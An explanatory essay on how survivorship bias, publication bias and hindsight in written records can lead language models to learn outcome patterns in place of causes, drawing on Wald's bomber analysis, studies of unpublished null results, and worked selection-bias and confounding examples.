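# Survivorship bias and hindsight in training text, and how to test whether a language model has learned causes

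## What it means to learn outcomes and not causes

Survivorship bias is the error of studying only the cases that passed a filter that depends on the outcome. Someone who learns about business from the histories of thriving companies risks this error, because the companies that failed left few histories. Hindsight is a related problem, in that an author who knows how events ended describes them differently from one who does not. Both problems can affect large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they learn from what people have written. A model may learn which features go with reported success without learning what causes success.

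Second World War bombers are the standard example. Suppose a hundred planes each take one hit, fifty in the engines and fifty in the fuselage. Twenty of the planes hit in the engines return, as do 45 of those hit in the fuselage. An officer who inspects the returned planes counts 45 fuselage holes and 20 engine holes, and would put extra armour on the fuselage. But the returned planes have fewer engine holes because engine hits brought down 60% of the planes that took them, while fuselage hits brought down only 10%.

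Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, worked out in about 1943 how to correct for survivorship bias in records of damage to planes. His memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), include a hypothetical raid in which 359 of 400 planes return with 202 hits between them. The engines make up 27% of the plane's surface but have 19% of the recorded hits, while the fuselage makes up 35% of the surface and has 39% of the hits.

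Wald begins with q, the chance that a plane survives a single hit anywhere. If one hit does not weaken the plane for the next, the planes that come home with j hits are a fraction q^j of all the planes that took j hits, so dividing each group by q^j puts the lost planes back. The restored groups must add up to the share of all planes that took any hit, here 40%, and q = 0.85 makes them do so. The chance of surviving a hit on one part is then

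q(part) = (part's share of recorded hits ÷ part's share of all hits) × q

Using surface area to estimate the share of all hits, the formula gives 0.61 for the engines and 0.95 for the fuselage. It also gives the correct result for the invented raid above. Engines have 20 of the 65 recorded holes and took half of all hits, and 65% of planes survived, so the formula gives 0.40, which is 20 in 50.

The formula needs to know how likely a hit is to land in each area of the plane, which can't be calculated from the returning planes alone. Wald points out that if every hole on the survivors is in the same area, this could mean that the guns never hit anywhere else or that every hit elsewhere was fatal. He proposed to get the missing information from outside the record, either from the known dispersion of the guns or by firing dummy bullets and recording where they landed.

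### What next-word prediction rewards

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it works through a very large body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the model to lower its loss, the average of −log of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains why this brings the model's probabilities closer to the frequencies in the training data, and why the resulting confidence is trustworthy only where those data represent the task. If most accounts of some kind of venture end in success, a model gets the lowest loss by giving success a high probability, regardless of what happened to the ventures nobody wrote about.

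The loss depends only on the text, not on the world it describes. In one theoretical framework for studying false statements by language models, a statement counts as a fact if the source of documents can produce it, and truth has no separate definition (*Innovation*, 2026). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that a model with only pretraining may repeat the errors of its corpus. They add that post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model answers, reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Survivorship bias is probably harder to remove this way, because every sentence in a selected record can be true, and a person who checks answers for false statements would then have nothing to mark down.

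### Seeing and doing

The claim that founders who dropped out of university succeed may describe an outcome pattern or a causal mechanism. An outcome pattern is a regularity that links features of a case to its reported result, whether or not the features produced it. A causal mechanism is the process by which changing one thing changes another, and it still holds when someone intervenes to make the change. People very easily mistake the pattern for the mechanism, as Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) found in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*. They showed some participants five billion-dollar start-ups, each with a founder who had graduated, and showed others the same five companies, each with a co-founder who had dropped out. All participants then bet on one of two unnamed founders, a graduate and a dropout, whom the experimenters said they would draw from a representative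 database.

Among people who had seen examples of graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen dropouts and 47% of those who had seen no examples. All 857 people in the analysis who saw examples had acknowledged that the examples were one-sided. When asked for their reasons, many gave causes that the examples had never mentioned, such as that graduating takes persistence or that dropouts are more creative.

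Success stories can still be informative. Lifchits and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to show that if a feature is more common in a representative sample of successes than in the whole population, then success is more likely with the feature than without it. This is Wald's formula applied to dropouts instead of engine hits. It divides the share of dropouts among successful founders by their share among all founders. But five vivid cases picked by an author are not a representative sample, and few readers know what share of all founders dropped out.

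Even complete records of every founder would not by themselves show whether dropping out causes success, because the success rate among dropouts is only an observation. A table by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, *3 layer causal hierarchy*, separates seeing from doing and gives each its own notation. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among cases where one observes X, such as the success rate among founders who happened to drop out. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X from outside, which statisticians call an intervention. In this example, it is the share of founders who would succeed if an experimenter made them drop out, whatever they would have chosen.

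The two numbers differ if, for example, students tend to leave university once their company has paying customers. Having customers makes success more likely and also prompts students to leave. A student who leaves because an adviser persuaded them to has no customers, and leaving does not bring any in. The third level of Pearl's table covers questions about whether X caused Y in a particular past case, such as whether Steve Jobs would have done as well with a degree.

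The same gap exists in a language model's own output. A word that a person wrote is evidence about hidden facts, such as what that person knew, but a word that the model produced is not. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) shows that the correct prediction of what comes next therefore depends on who wrote the earlier words, even when the words are identical. The two predictions differ little if the rest of the text already establishes the hidden facts, but they can differ greatly if it doesn't.

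### Three separate errors

A model trained on selected records can misjudge the base rate, which is the share of all attempts, recorded or not, that succeed. In Scientific American's *How the Survivor Bias Distorts Reality*, the investor David Cowan roughly estimates this rate for founders who want venture capital. About one start-up in 13 gets funding, and the number of stock-market flotations and large acquisitions in a typical year is 13% of the number funded, so each wealthy founder has about 100 unsuccessful counterparts. A model can also make mistakes when it compares two courses of action or explains why something works.

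Each of these errors can occur without the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of founders succeed if they leave university and 2% if they stay, that half leave and half stay, and that the whole advantage of staying comes from meeting co-founders.

| | Chance if the founder leaves | Chance if the founder stays | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1% | 2% | Students meet co-founders |
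| Wrong base rate | 34% | 51% | Students meet co-founders |
| Wrong comparison | 2% | 1% | Students meet co-founders, but lectures cost more than that is worth |
| Wrong account | 1% | 2% | Investors trust a diploma |

The model with the wrong base rate gives sound advice about whether to stay in school but very bad advice about whether to start a company. Its numbers match a record that keeps every success but only one in fifty failures, regardless of schooling. The model with the wrong comparison has the right overall rate, 1.5%, and correctly predicts that co-founders matter, but it advises students to drop out.

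The model with the wrong account appears to make no errors until circumstances change. For a correspondence degree, which brings a diploma but no classmates, it will predict 2% when the true figure is 1%. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a medical example of the same failure, in which a program may score 99% on a set of chest X-rays because hospital watermarks happen to go with certain diagnoses. It would lose that accuracy on images from a hospital that marks them differently.

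### Missing cases and known endings

Survivorship bias and hindsight often occur together, but they are different faults in a record and require different fixes. Imagine an archive that contains the daily diaries of every founder who became rich and no one else's. The diarists did not know how things would end, so the entries contain no hindsight, but the founders who failed are missing. Adding their diaries would fix the archive. Now imagine an archive with a profile of every company ever founded, each written after the company's fate was clear. No company is missing, but the same stubborn chief executive may be described as determined if the company succeeded and as deaf to advice if it went bankrupt. Fixing this archive requires documents written before the outcome.

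Jim Collins's bestseller *Good to Great* shows both survivorship bias and hindsight. Collins picked 11 companies out of 1,435 because their shares had beaten the market over 40 years, and then looked for what they had in common. According to Scientific American, the economist Gary Smith objects that this procedure describes the past without predicting anything. From 2001 through 2012, six of the 11 did worse than the market, which is roughly what chance would give with so few companies. The result shows that the shared traits were a poor guide to later performance, not that they did harm.

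Hindsight has also shaped the story of Wald's bombers. In the popular version, Wald tells the air force to armour the engines and the air force obeys. That scene was reconstructed by people who knew what the mathematics would come to mean. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found that the memoranda are highly technical and recommend nothing. A later note by W. Allen Wallis, whose memoir is the main source on Wald's group, does confirm that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most holes.

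An experiment on artificial data gives a formal parallel to hindsight. Arpit (2026), in *CausalNTP*, built a small system in which causes determine each quantity's value and chance then flips its sign with some probability p, for example one time in ten. The flip represents luck, and it affects everything downstream. A transformer, the kind of network inside current language models, had to predict one quantity from others earlier in the sequence, which sometimes included that quantity's own effects.

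Consequences contain information about the flip, so using them helps a predictor match the recorded value, but they add no information about the value that the causes alone would have set. Arpit proves that the best predictor with access to the consequences has a lower training loss than the best predictor without them, but a larger error against that causal value. The best predictor without them gives (1 − 2p) times the causal value, which is 80% of it when one value in ten is flipped, because the causes don't show which values were flipped. Trained networks behaved the same way. Artificial sequences have no narrators, so this is an analogy for retrospective text and not a measurement of it, but it shows how a training objective can reward a model for interpreting events in light of how they ended.

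Researchers disagree about whether models trained on ordinary text learn more than outcome patterns. Pearl, in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, argues that a system working in a purely statistical mode cannot even express questions about interventions, let alone answer them. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) complicates that view by reporting that language models learned the direction of cause and effect from evidence about interventions in 41 of 50 test cases. When observed correlations competed with that evidence, the count fell to 18, and the models got the direction backwards in 19 cases. Erasing the correlations from the context restored much of the ability. A model can evidently have causal knowledge and still answer from the correlations, so a wrong answer does not prove that it lacks the knowledge.

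Right answers are also hard to interpret. *CausalGame* (2026) tested 30 models in games with hidden causes and selection bias, and found that a high survival rate in the game did not imply causal understanding. A test on new text from the usual sources would show even less, because that text passed through the same filter as the training text, and a model that puts a dropout's chances at 34% could score well on it. The remaining questions are which of these errors language models make, about the base rate, the comparison or the reason, and what a test would need to include to detect them.

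## How success and hindsight enter the written record

An experiment or a company can influence a language model only if someone writes about it, a journal or newspaper publishes the account, a copy survives, and a developer includes that copy in the training data. Success or failure can change the odds at each step, and the effects multiply. If a success is twice as likely as a failure to get through each of three of these steps, it is eight times as likely to get through all three. The best measurements come from science and cover the first two steps.

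### Studies that nobody writes up

A study that finds no detectable effect has a null result. To learn how many null results go unpublished, researchers need a list of every study, including those that never led to a paper. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) had such a list for *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*. They followed 221 experiments conducted between 2002 and 2012 through TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists on representative samples of adults. Reviewers had approved every proposal, and TESS required samples large enough to detect an effect, so poor quality does not easily explain why some studies never led to a paper.

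Franco and colleagues searched for a paper from each study and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found no record. They called a result strong if the data supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if the data supported few or none, and mixed otherwise.

| Result | Studies | No paper | Unpublished paper | Published paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |
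| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |

Most of the missing null results were never written up. Researchers wrote up 96% of the strong results but only 35% of the null ones. Once written, papers were published at similar rates, 64% for strong results and 59% for null results. Null results made up 22% of the studies that TESS ran but only 9% of those that were published.

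Editors may still have caused some of the loss indirectly. Of 26 authors who explained in detail why they had not written up a null result, 15 believed that no journal would want it. Nine had given priority to other projects. Two authors later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit. Their stronger studies, which had found null results, are missing from the literature.

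With the TESS list, a reader can correct the published record the way Wald corrected the damage counts. Null results had a 21% chance of publication, and dividing the 10 published ones by that chance recovers the original 48. Few fields have a list like this, and without one a reader can't calculate the chance of publication.

### What journals print

Medicine shows a similar imbalance. Journals published 98% of the antidepressant trials with positive results but 48% of those with negative results, according to figures cited in *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*. Across science as a whole, a 2012 study by Daniele Fanelli of more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 found that the share reporting positive results was above 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005 (cited in Lee, 2026, *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*). *Investigating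 the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) estimates that 89.6% of 3,066 results in a sample of papers in those fields from 2009 to 2018 were statistically significant.

A high rate of positive results does not by itself prove that negative ones are missing, because researchers might be good at choosing true hypotheses. Registered Reports offer a way to check. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that, in this format, a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect data. If the journal accepts the plan, it guarantees to publish the paper whatever the results, provided that the researchers follow the agreed methods. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

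Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Publication bias probably explains much of this difference, but not necessarily all. Registered Reports also limit authors' freedom to try several analyses until one works, so they should contain fewer false positives. Researchers also choose the format themselves, perhaps more often for hypotheses they doubt. Two other comparisons looked at preregistration more broadly, where authors commit to a plan in advance but usually have no guarantee of publication, and found smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* gives the rates of positive results as 64% for preregistered studies against 79% for ordinary papers in one comparison,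 and 48% against 66% in the other. The rate for ordinary papers ranges from 66% to 96% across the three comparisons, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which papers and hypotheses researchers count.

Parapsychology is an interesting test because most scientists believe it has no real effects to find. If they are right, about 5% of tests should come out significant by chance at the usual threshold. *Registered reports*, an analysis of early experiments on extrasensory perception and psychokinesis, found that 28.4% of the tests in ordinary papers were significant, compared with 8.4% in papers that journals had reviewed in advance. The 8.4% figure is statistically compatible with 5%.

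Results that are too consistent can also reveal selection in published papers. Suppose that an article reports four experiments, each with a 60% chance of detecting an effect. All four should succeed only 13% of the time, so a long run of such articles with perfect records would be suspicious. *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* (Francis, Tanzman and Matthews, 2014) applied this reasoning to 18 articles that reported at least four studies each. In 15 of them, the experiments succeeded more often than their sample sizes and effects could plausibly explain. The researchers who ran these experiments might have left out null findings, but they might also have used unsuitable analyses or proposed a theory that did not follow from their data.

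Sometimes the negative result is missing because the researchers made the test too easy. Lee describes a review of 82 articles about using machine learning to solve equations for fluids. In 93% of them, the researchers claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims were based on comparisons with weak versions of those methods. Even a complete collection of the 82 articles would therefore give a false impression of how well the technique works.

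### The null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a single number for how much a scientific literature overstates its success. The paper is about AI scientist systems, which read papers, propose hypotheses and test them. It defines the null result gap as

Δ = P(presented as positive | published) − P(true or replicates | published)

A result replicates if other researchers repeat the study and get the same result. For psychology, Chauhan uses 0.92 for the first term and 0.36 for the second, because about 36% of the results replicated when a large project repeated 100 studies. The gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan gives no source for the 0.92, but it is close to the 91.5% rate for psychology in an earlier study by Fanelli. Scheel uses that study for comparison in *Positive result rates in psychology*.

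The null result gap measures how far published studies claim more than they can support. Despite its name, it does not measure how many null results are missing, because both of its terms are conditional on publication. For example, two fields might each publish 100 papers, of which 92 report positive results and 36 of those 92 replicate. Researchers in the first field ran no other studies, while those in the second ran another 900, found nothing and left the results unpublished. The gap is 0.56 in both fields, even though a reader of the second is missing nine-tenths of the evidence.

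If the second field published its other 900 studies, and all the hypotheses behind null results were false, its gap would fall to 0.056, because the same 56 overstated claims would make up a much smaller share of the published literature. TESS researchers never wrote up 65% of their null results. That figure directly measures missing studies, but Chauhan's calculation does not include it.

A failed replication also doesn't prove that the original claim was false. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* notes that a replication can miss a real effect, be poorly designed, or differ from the original in an important way. Its replications tested positive claims from 164 papers, and 49.3% of the papers held up by the usual test of statistical significance. Across 13 ways of judging success, the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure came from a method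 that pools the new data with the original, so that figure is not an independent check.

Subtracting these rates from the 89.6% of results that were positive gives a gap of 40 points by the usual test and 15 to 61 points by the others. A gap of 0.56 therefore does not mean that 56% of published claims are false. Even claims that replicate may be exaggerated. The median effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Some of that decline is expected because the replication project chose only positive results, which are more likely to have benefited from luck.

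Chauhan then estimates how much an AI scientist system would amplify the gap, multiplying 1.4 for finding papers, 1.3 for summarising them and 1.2 for judging the resulting ideas to get 2.18. These multipliers are assumptions loosely based on related research, and Chauhan describes them as first-order estimates, not measurements of a working system. Chauhan also defines each multiplier as at least 1, so the calculation could never show that a system reduces the bias.

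### Companies that leave no trace

Business has no equivalent of the TESS list for most of what companies try. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), the organisational theorist Jerker Denrell argued that this gap distorts what managers learn from each other. Managers study the companies still operating, so a risky practice can look better than it is because the firms it ruined have closed.

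Suppose 100 firms follow a bold strategy and 100 follow a cautious one. Of the bold firms, 20 earn a 30% return and 80 go bankrupt. All of the cautious firms survive and earn 10%. A consultant who compares only the survivors will find that bold firms earn three times as much, and may recommend a strategy that bankrupts four firms in five. The missing failures reverse the comparison between the two strategies, which is worse than making business in general look too easy. Denrell's argument is theoretical and does not measure how many failures business books and magazines leave out.

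Press coverage and preservation probably add to the problem. A company that closes usually stops paying for its website, while a thriving one may maintain an archive and commission a history. But journalists also write at length about spectacular collapses, and Enron and Theranos have inspired far more books than most profitable companies. Ordinary business failures, such as a restaurant that never attracted enough customers or an app that few people downloaded, are the most likely to vanish.

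### Stories told from the end

Surviving accounts usually come from people who know what happened next. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how this knowledge affects judgement. He asked students to read a short passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814, and then estimate the chances of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one.

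Fischhoff had some students read only the passage. Others also read a sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. The outcome varied by group, so most of these students were told something false. He asked all the students to judge how likely each outcome had been, given the events in the passage.

Students who did not know the ending gave the British about a 34% chance of victory, on average, while those who believed the British had won gave them about 57%. The chance given to a Gurkha victory was about 21% among students who did not know the ending and about 38% among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. The ending students read also affected which facts in the passage they considered relevant. In another experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they still overestimated its probability.

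An author can make the same mistake without writing anything false. Someone who knows a company went bankrupt may mention the warning signs and leave out the reasons for optimism, because the warning signs now seem more relevant. Readers will think the bankruptcy was easier to predict than it was. A language model may learn to associate those warning signs with bankruptcy, even if they were just as common at companies that did well.

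Some sentences have hindsight built into their meaning. In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), the philosopher Arthur Danto used the term "narrative sentences" for sentences that describe an event by referring to a later one, such as "The Thirty Years' War began in 1618." Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who writes down everything that happens, including people's thoughts, at the moment it happens. Even this chronicler could not have written that sentence in 1618, because nobody knew how long the war would last.

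Danto did not consider such sentences mistakes. Describing events by their consequences is a large part of what historians do. An editor therefore cannot remove all the hindsight from a history by deleting a few overconfident phrases. A description of an early event can also reveal what happened later, which leads to lookahead bias when researchers test a model's forecasts on past events.

Other signs of hindsight are easier to mark. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) gives instructions for finding passages in news articles that could bias a reader. The instructions for hindsight cover phrases that make an outcome seem inevitable (such as "anyone could have seen this coming"), blame that makes sense only if the outcome was predictable, and articles that cite early warnings while ignoring the uncertainty at the time. An article does not count as hindsight if it says that analysts disagreed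 and the critics turned out to be right.

Two trained annotators applied these instructions to 50 articles, and one of the researchers settled their disagreements. In the final labels, 11 articles contain hindsight. The annotators agreed better on which articles contained hindsight than on which contained any of the other eight kinds of bias, but worse on exactly which words expressed it. The articles covered subjects such as COVID-19, climate change and the war in Ukraine. Many of these stories were still unfolding, so histories and company profiles may well contain more hindsight.

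Language models cannot yet reliably find hindsight in text. Fettach and De Bie tested six models and found that, even with ten example articles, the models flagged hindsight in an average of 7.5 articles. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged it in only 1.7. A developer who used one of these models to remove hindsight from training text would probably miss much of it.

Hindsight enters scientific papers when an author looks at the data, thinks of a hypothesis that fits, and presents it as a prediction. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* lists this among the questionable practices that are particularly common in psychology and psychiatry. Registered Reports make this difficult because authors must state their hypotheses before they have any data. The format therefore helps with both faults in the record, because it keeps null results from going unpublished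 and preserves what the researchers expected before they knew the answer.

### Records of what went wrong

Many kinds of writing cover failure more than success. Newspapers report plane crashes but not the thousands of safe landings. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes detailed investigation reports on aviation accidents, but no agency publishes an investigation of an uneventful flight. Software engineers write post-mortems, which explain what caused an outage, and record faults in bug trackers. Help forums are full of people whose programs will not run.

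Fettach and De Bie found that 23 of their 50 news articles gave negative information more weight or detail than the facts justified. This is indirect evidence about how editors choose subjects, because it measures how journalists wrote about them. The articles covered a pandemic and a war, so they are also weak evidence about the news in general.

Records of failure contain information that success stories leave out, but they are also selected by outcome. Suppose 60% of accident reports mention a tired crew. This would be alarming if crews were tired on 10% of safe flights, but would mean very little if they were tired on 60%. An investigator needs to know about the safe flights to tell the difference, just as Wald needed to know where enemy fire hit all the planes, not only the ones that returned.

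Failure records also vary in how much hindsight they contain. Someone writing an accident report knows that the plane crashed, and may see a clear warning in an instrument reading that would have seemed unimportant on any other day. In a bug tracker, the first entries often come from people who don't yet know what is wrong, and their wrong guesses stay in the record, with dates. This makes a bug tracker more like the founders' diaries described earlier, except that it over-represents things that broke.

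Combining records that overrepresent success with records that overrepresent failure does not necessarily correct either bias. A collection with equal amounts of text about success and failure could still contain too many plane crashes and too few failed psychology experiments, because psychologists never wrote up some null results. A model trained on it might overestimate both the chance that a new experiment will succeed and the chance that a routine flight will crash.

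### What reaches the training data

Developers' decisions about which text to keep can also change the balance between success and failure. They rarely choose documents by outcome, but some genres record more failure than others. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a collection of training text for language models that prioritizes Dutch. Its creators preferred carefully edited sources and avoided Reddit and most of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, to reduce offensive and discriminatory content. These choices may also have excluded many complaints, abandoned projects and requests for help, though the creators did not measure this.

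Chauhan proposes that scientists who use AI systems publish the null-result coverage of the text those systems rely on. This is the share of all recorded scientific claims whose outcome is negative, null, failed or contradicted. The paper's sample disclosure form gives 8% for an invented chemistry system.

No one appears to have published a measurement of this kind for an actual pretraining corpus, or one that covers business, engineering or everyday life. The evidence from journals is strong enough to expect that a model's training text will contain too little about failed experiments in psychology and medicine. For most other subjects, even the direction of the bias is uncertain.

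## What a text predictor can learn about causes from selected records

Suppose 500 firms follow a bold strategy, 500 follow a cautious one, and 10% of each group succeed. A language model can learn about these firms only from articles.

If the press covers 60% of successes and 2% of failures, then 30 of the 50 successful bold firms and nine of the 450 failed ones appear in print. The recorded success rate for bold firms is 30 out of 39, or 77%, and the rate for cautious firms is the same. But reporters might prefer bold winners. If they cover 90% of bold successes, 30% of cautious successes and 2% of all failures, the recorded success rates become 83% for bold firms and 63% for cautious ones.

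| | Bold successes | Bold failures | Cautious successes | Cautious failures | Success rate, bold | Success rate, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 50 | 450 | 50 | 450 | 10% | 10% |
| Press ignores strategy | 30 | 9 | 30 | 9 | 77% | 77% |
| Press prefers bold winners | 45 | 9 | 15 | 9 | 83% | 63% |

A model trained on the press that ignores strategy would greatly overestimate a new firm's chances but correctly treat the two strategies as equal. A model trained on the press that prefers bold winners would misjudge both the firm's chances and the comparison between strategies. More articles from the same reporters would not help either model, because the proportions would stay the same.

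The imbalance could be larger in real text because a successful firm usually gets more than one article. If the press that ignores strategy writes ten articles about each success it covers and one about each failure, 97% of its articles describe successes.

### Why some comparisons survive

The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, which is 50 to 450, or 1 to 9, for both kinds of firm. Let s be the share of successes that the press covers and f the share of failures. Then

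recorded odds = (successes × s) ÷ (failures × f) = true odds × (s ÷ f)

For the press that ignores strategy, s ÷ f is 0.60 ÷ 0.02 = 30, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 30 to 9. The odds for bold and cautious firms both rise by a factor of 30, so the ratio between them, called the odds ratio, stays the same. In general, selection that depends only on the outcome distorts every success rate but leaves the odds ratio unchanged.

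If coverage also depends on strategy, the two multipliers can differ:

recorded odds ratio = true odds ratio × (s ÷ f for bold firms) ÷ (s ÷ f for cautious firms)

The press that prefers bold winners multiplies the odds by 45 for bold firms and by 15 for cautious ones, so the recorded odds ratio is 3, although the true one is 1. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) gives a short proof of this formula, which was already well known.

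Medical researchers deliberately use the same fact in case-control studies. They recruit people who have a disease and a comparison group who don't, so the sick make up a far larger share of the study than of the population. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) explains that researchers usually report odds ratios from such studies because they do not depend on how common the outcome is.

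An odds ratio shows which group does better, but it misleads people who read it as a difference in success rates. Suppose bold firms do succeed twice as often as cautious ones, 20% of the time against 10%. The press that ignores strategy would then publish accounts of 60 successful and 8 failed bold firms, a success rate of 88%, against the same 77% for cautious firms. The odds ratio is 2.25 both in the world and in the record, but in the record a strategy that doubles a firm's chances appears to improve them by about 15%.

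Reporters who find bold firms interesting may even make boldness look bad. They might cover 90% of bold successes and 60% of cautious ones, but also 10% of bold failures and 2% of cautious ones, because a daring firm's collapse makes a good story. With the original 10% success rates, the record would then contain 45 bold successes and 45 bold failures, a success rate of 50%, compared with 77% for cautious firms. Boldness looks worse because it made coverage five times as likely for failures but only 1.5 times as likely for successes. Jiang and Ding show that rough knowledge of this kind can sometimes establish the direction of a bias even if nobody knows the coverage rates.

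Fairly small differences in coverage can create a false advantage. Jiang and Ding discuss a study in which the odds ratio between sudden infant death syndrome and a mother's use of antibiotics during pregnancy was 1.42. Selection could produce that ratio even if there were no true association, provided it multiplied the odds ratio by 1.42. In the example of the firms, selection would have about this effect if the press covered 60% of bold successes, 42% of cautious successes, and the same share of bold and cautious failures.

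### When no failures appear

If the press covers no failures, f is zero and the recorded odds are undefined, because every firm in the archive succeeded, whatever its strategy. Suppose the press covers 60% of successes, and the archive describes 30 bold firms and 30 cautious ones. Then 50 firms of each kind succeeded. We would expect the same archive if 500 firms had tried each strategy and 10% of each group had succeeded, or if 100 firms had been bold and 900 cautious, with half of the bold firms and fewer than 6% of the cautious ones succeeding.

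Nothing in the archive distinguishes these two situations, so a model that reads only the archive can't compare the strategies. It could compare them if it also had a count of how many firms tried each strategy, perhaps from a business register. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) calls the equivalent design in medicine case-population sampling, because researchers compare people who had the outcome with the general population rather than with people who didn't. The design doesn't require identifying any failures, but it still gives the wrong answer if the press prefers one kind of winner.

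### What outside information can repair

*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) proves exactly when selected data are enough to recover a success rate. Someone who has only the selected record can work out how often bold firms succeed if, among those firms, being recorded is unrelated to success. If success affects which firms are recorded, no method can recover the rate without further assumptions, however large the record.

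To prove this, Bareinboim and colleagues construct two worlds with different success rates that produce the same record. The firms example has such a pair. In one world, 10% of firms succeed, and the press covers 60% of successes and 2% of failures. In the other, 77% of firms succeed, and the press covers about one firm in 13, chosen at random. Both worlds produce articles about 30 successes and nine failures for each strategy, so no analysis of the articles could reveal which world they came from.

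Information from outside the record can sometimes solve the problem. If coverage depends only on the outcome, knowing the overall base rate is enough. In the earlier case, 20% of bold firms and 10% of cautious ones succeed, for a total of 150 successes and 850 failures, but the record has only 90 successes and 17 failures. To correct for this, we can multiply the recorded successes by 150/90 and the recorded failures by 850/17. The 60 successful and 8 failed bold firms in the record then become 100 and 400, which gives the correct success rate of 20%. The same multipliers give 10% for cautious firms.

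This correction fails for the press that prefers bold winners. Scaling its record to match the true base rate of 10% gives bold firms a success rate of 14% and cautious firms 5%, when both should be 10%. Telling a language model how rarely firms succeed could therefore make its probabilities more realistic but leave them wrongly implying that boldness helps.

Researchers can also correct the bias if they can measure what determined coverage. Suppose that reporters choose firms by location, not success. Of the 500 bold firms, 100 are in the capital, where 30% succeed, and 400 are elsewhere, where 5% succeed. Reporters cover half the firms in the capital and 5% of the rest. The recorded success rate is 23%, because the capital is overrepresented. But reporters didn't consider success when choosing among firms in the same place, so the recorded rates of 30% and 5% are right. If researchers learn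 from a business register that a fifth of bold firms are in the capital, they can weight the two rates accordingly and get the true overall rate of 10%.

Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that these methods require a lot of knowledge about how cases entered the data. A developer who collects billions of web pages has very little of it. Some articles exist because a firm succeeded, others because the firm hired a publicist or because its founder was already famous. It would be hard to list all such reasons, let alone find population figures for each.

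### Complete records can still mislead

Even an unselected record may be misleading about what would happen if someone intervened, as with the founders who left university. Suppose a register describes all 1,000 firms and 10% of each group succeed, as before. Rich investors back half of the firms, and those firms are much more likely to choose the bold strategy.

| | Bold firms | Of these, succeed | Cautious firms | Of these, succeed |
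|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich investors | 400 | 48 (12%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |
| No rich investors | 100 | 2 (2%) | 400 | 32 (8%) |
| All | 500 | 50 (10%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |

Boldness lowers the chance of success by six percentage points both with and without rich investors. The totals don't show this because most bold firms have rich investors, which improves their chances. If nothing else influences both strategy and success, 7% of the 1,000 firms would succeed if all were made bold, compared with 13% if all were made cautious. A model that predicted 10% for each strategy would match the register perfectly but be no help in choosing between them.

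This problem is confounding, in which a common cause affects both the action and the outcome. In selection, the action or the outcome affects whether a case enters the data. An experimenter can remove confounding by assigning strategies at random, but this does not prevent selection. Newspapers may still ignore the failures, and most of the null results from the randomized TESS experiments were not published.

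Bareinboim and colleagues give conditions under which a researcher can use one set of extra variables to correct for both faults in a record and estimate the effect of an action. In the example, the researcher would need to know each firm's investors, and coverage would have to be unrelated to success among firms with the same strategy and the same kind of investor. The researcher would then average the record's success rates for each kind of investor, weighting each rate by that kind's share of the whole population.

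### How the winners won

Searching a record for what winners did can also be misleading when the record is complete and unconfounded, because some winners were lucky. Suppose that a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 5 or −15 with equal chance. The gamble loses 5 on average. But everyone who received 5 had gambled, so a model that has learned to predict actions from their results will gamble whenever someone requests 5.

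*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies this problem in systems such as Decision Transformer. Such a system learns from records of past play to predict a player's next action from the situation and the score the player went on to get. A user then requests a high score, and the system takes the actions it predicts.

In the simplest test, one action always paid 1 and two others were gambles that lost money on average. One of the gambles lost 2.5 on average but sometimes paid 1, and it produced a third of the training records that ended with a payment of 1. A network that copies these records perfectly and is asked for a payment of 1 will earn an average of (1/3 × −2.5) + (2/3 × 1), or about −0.17. When Paster and colleagues ran the test, Decision Transformer's best average was −0.02, although always choosing the safe action would have earned 1.

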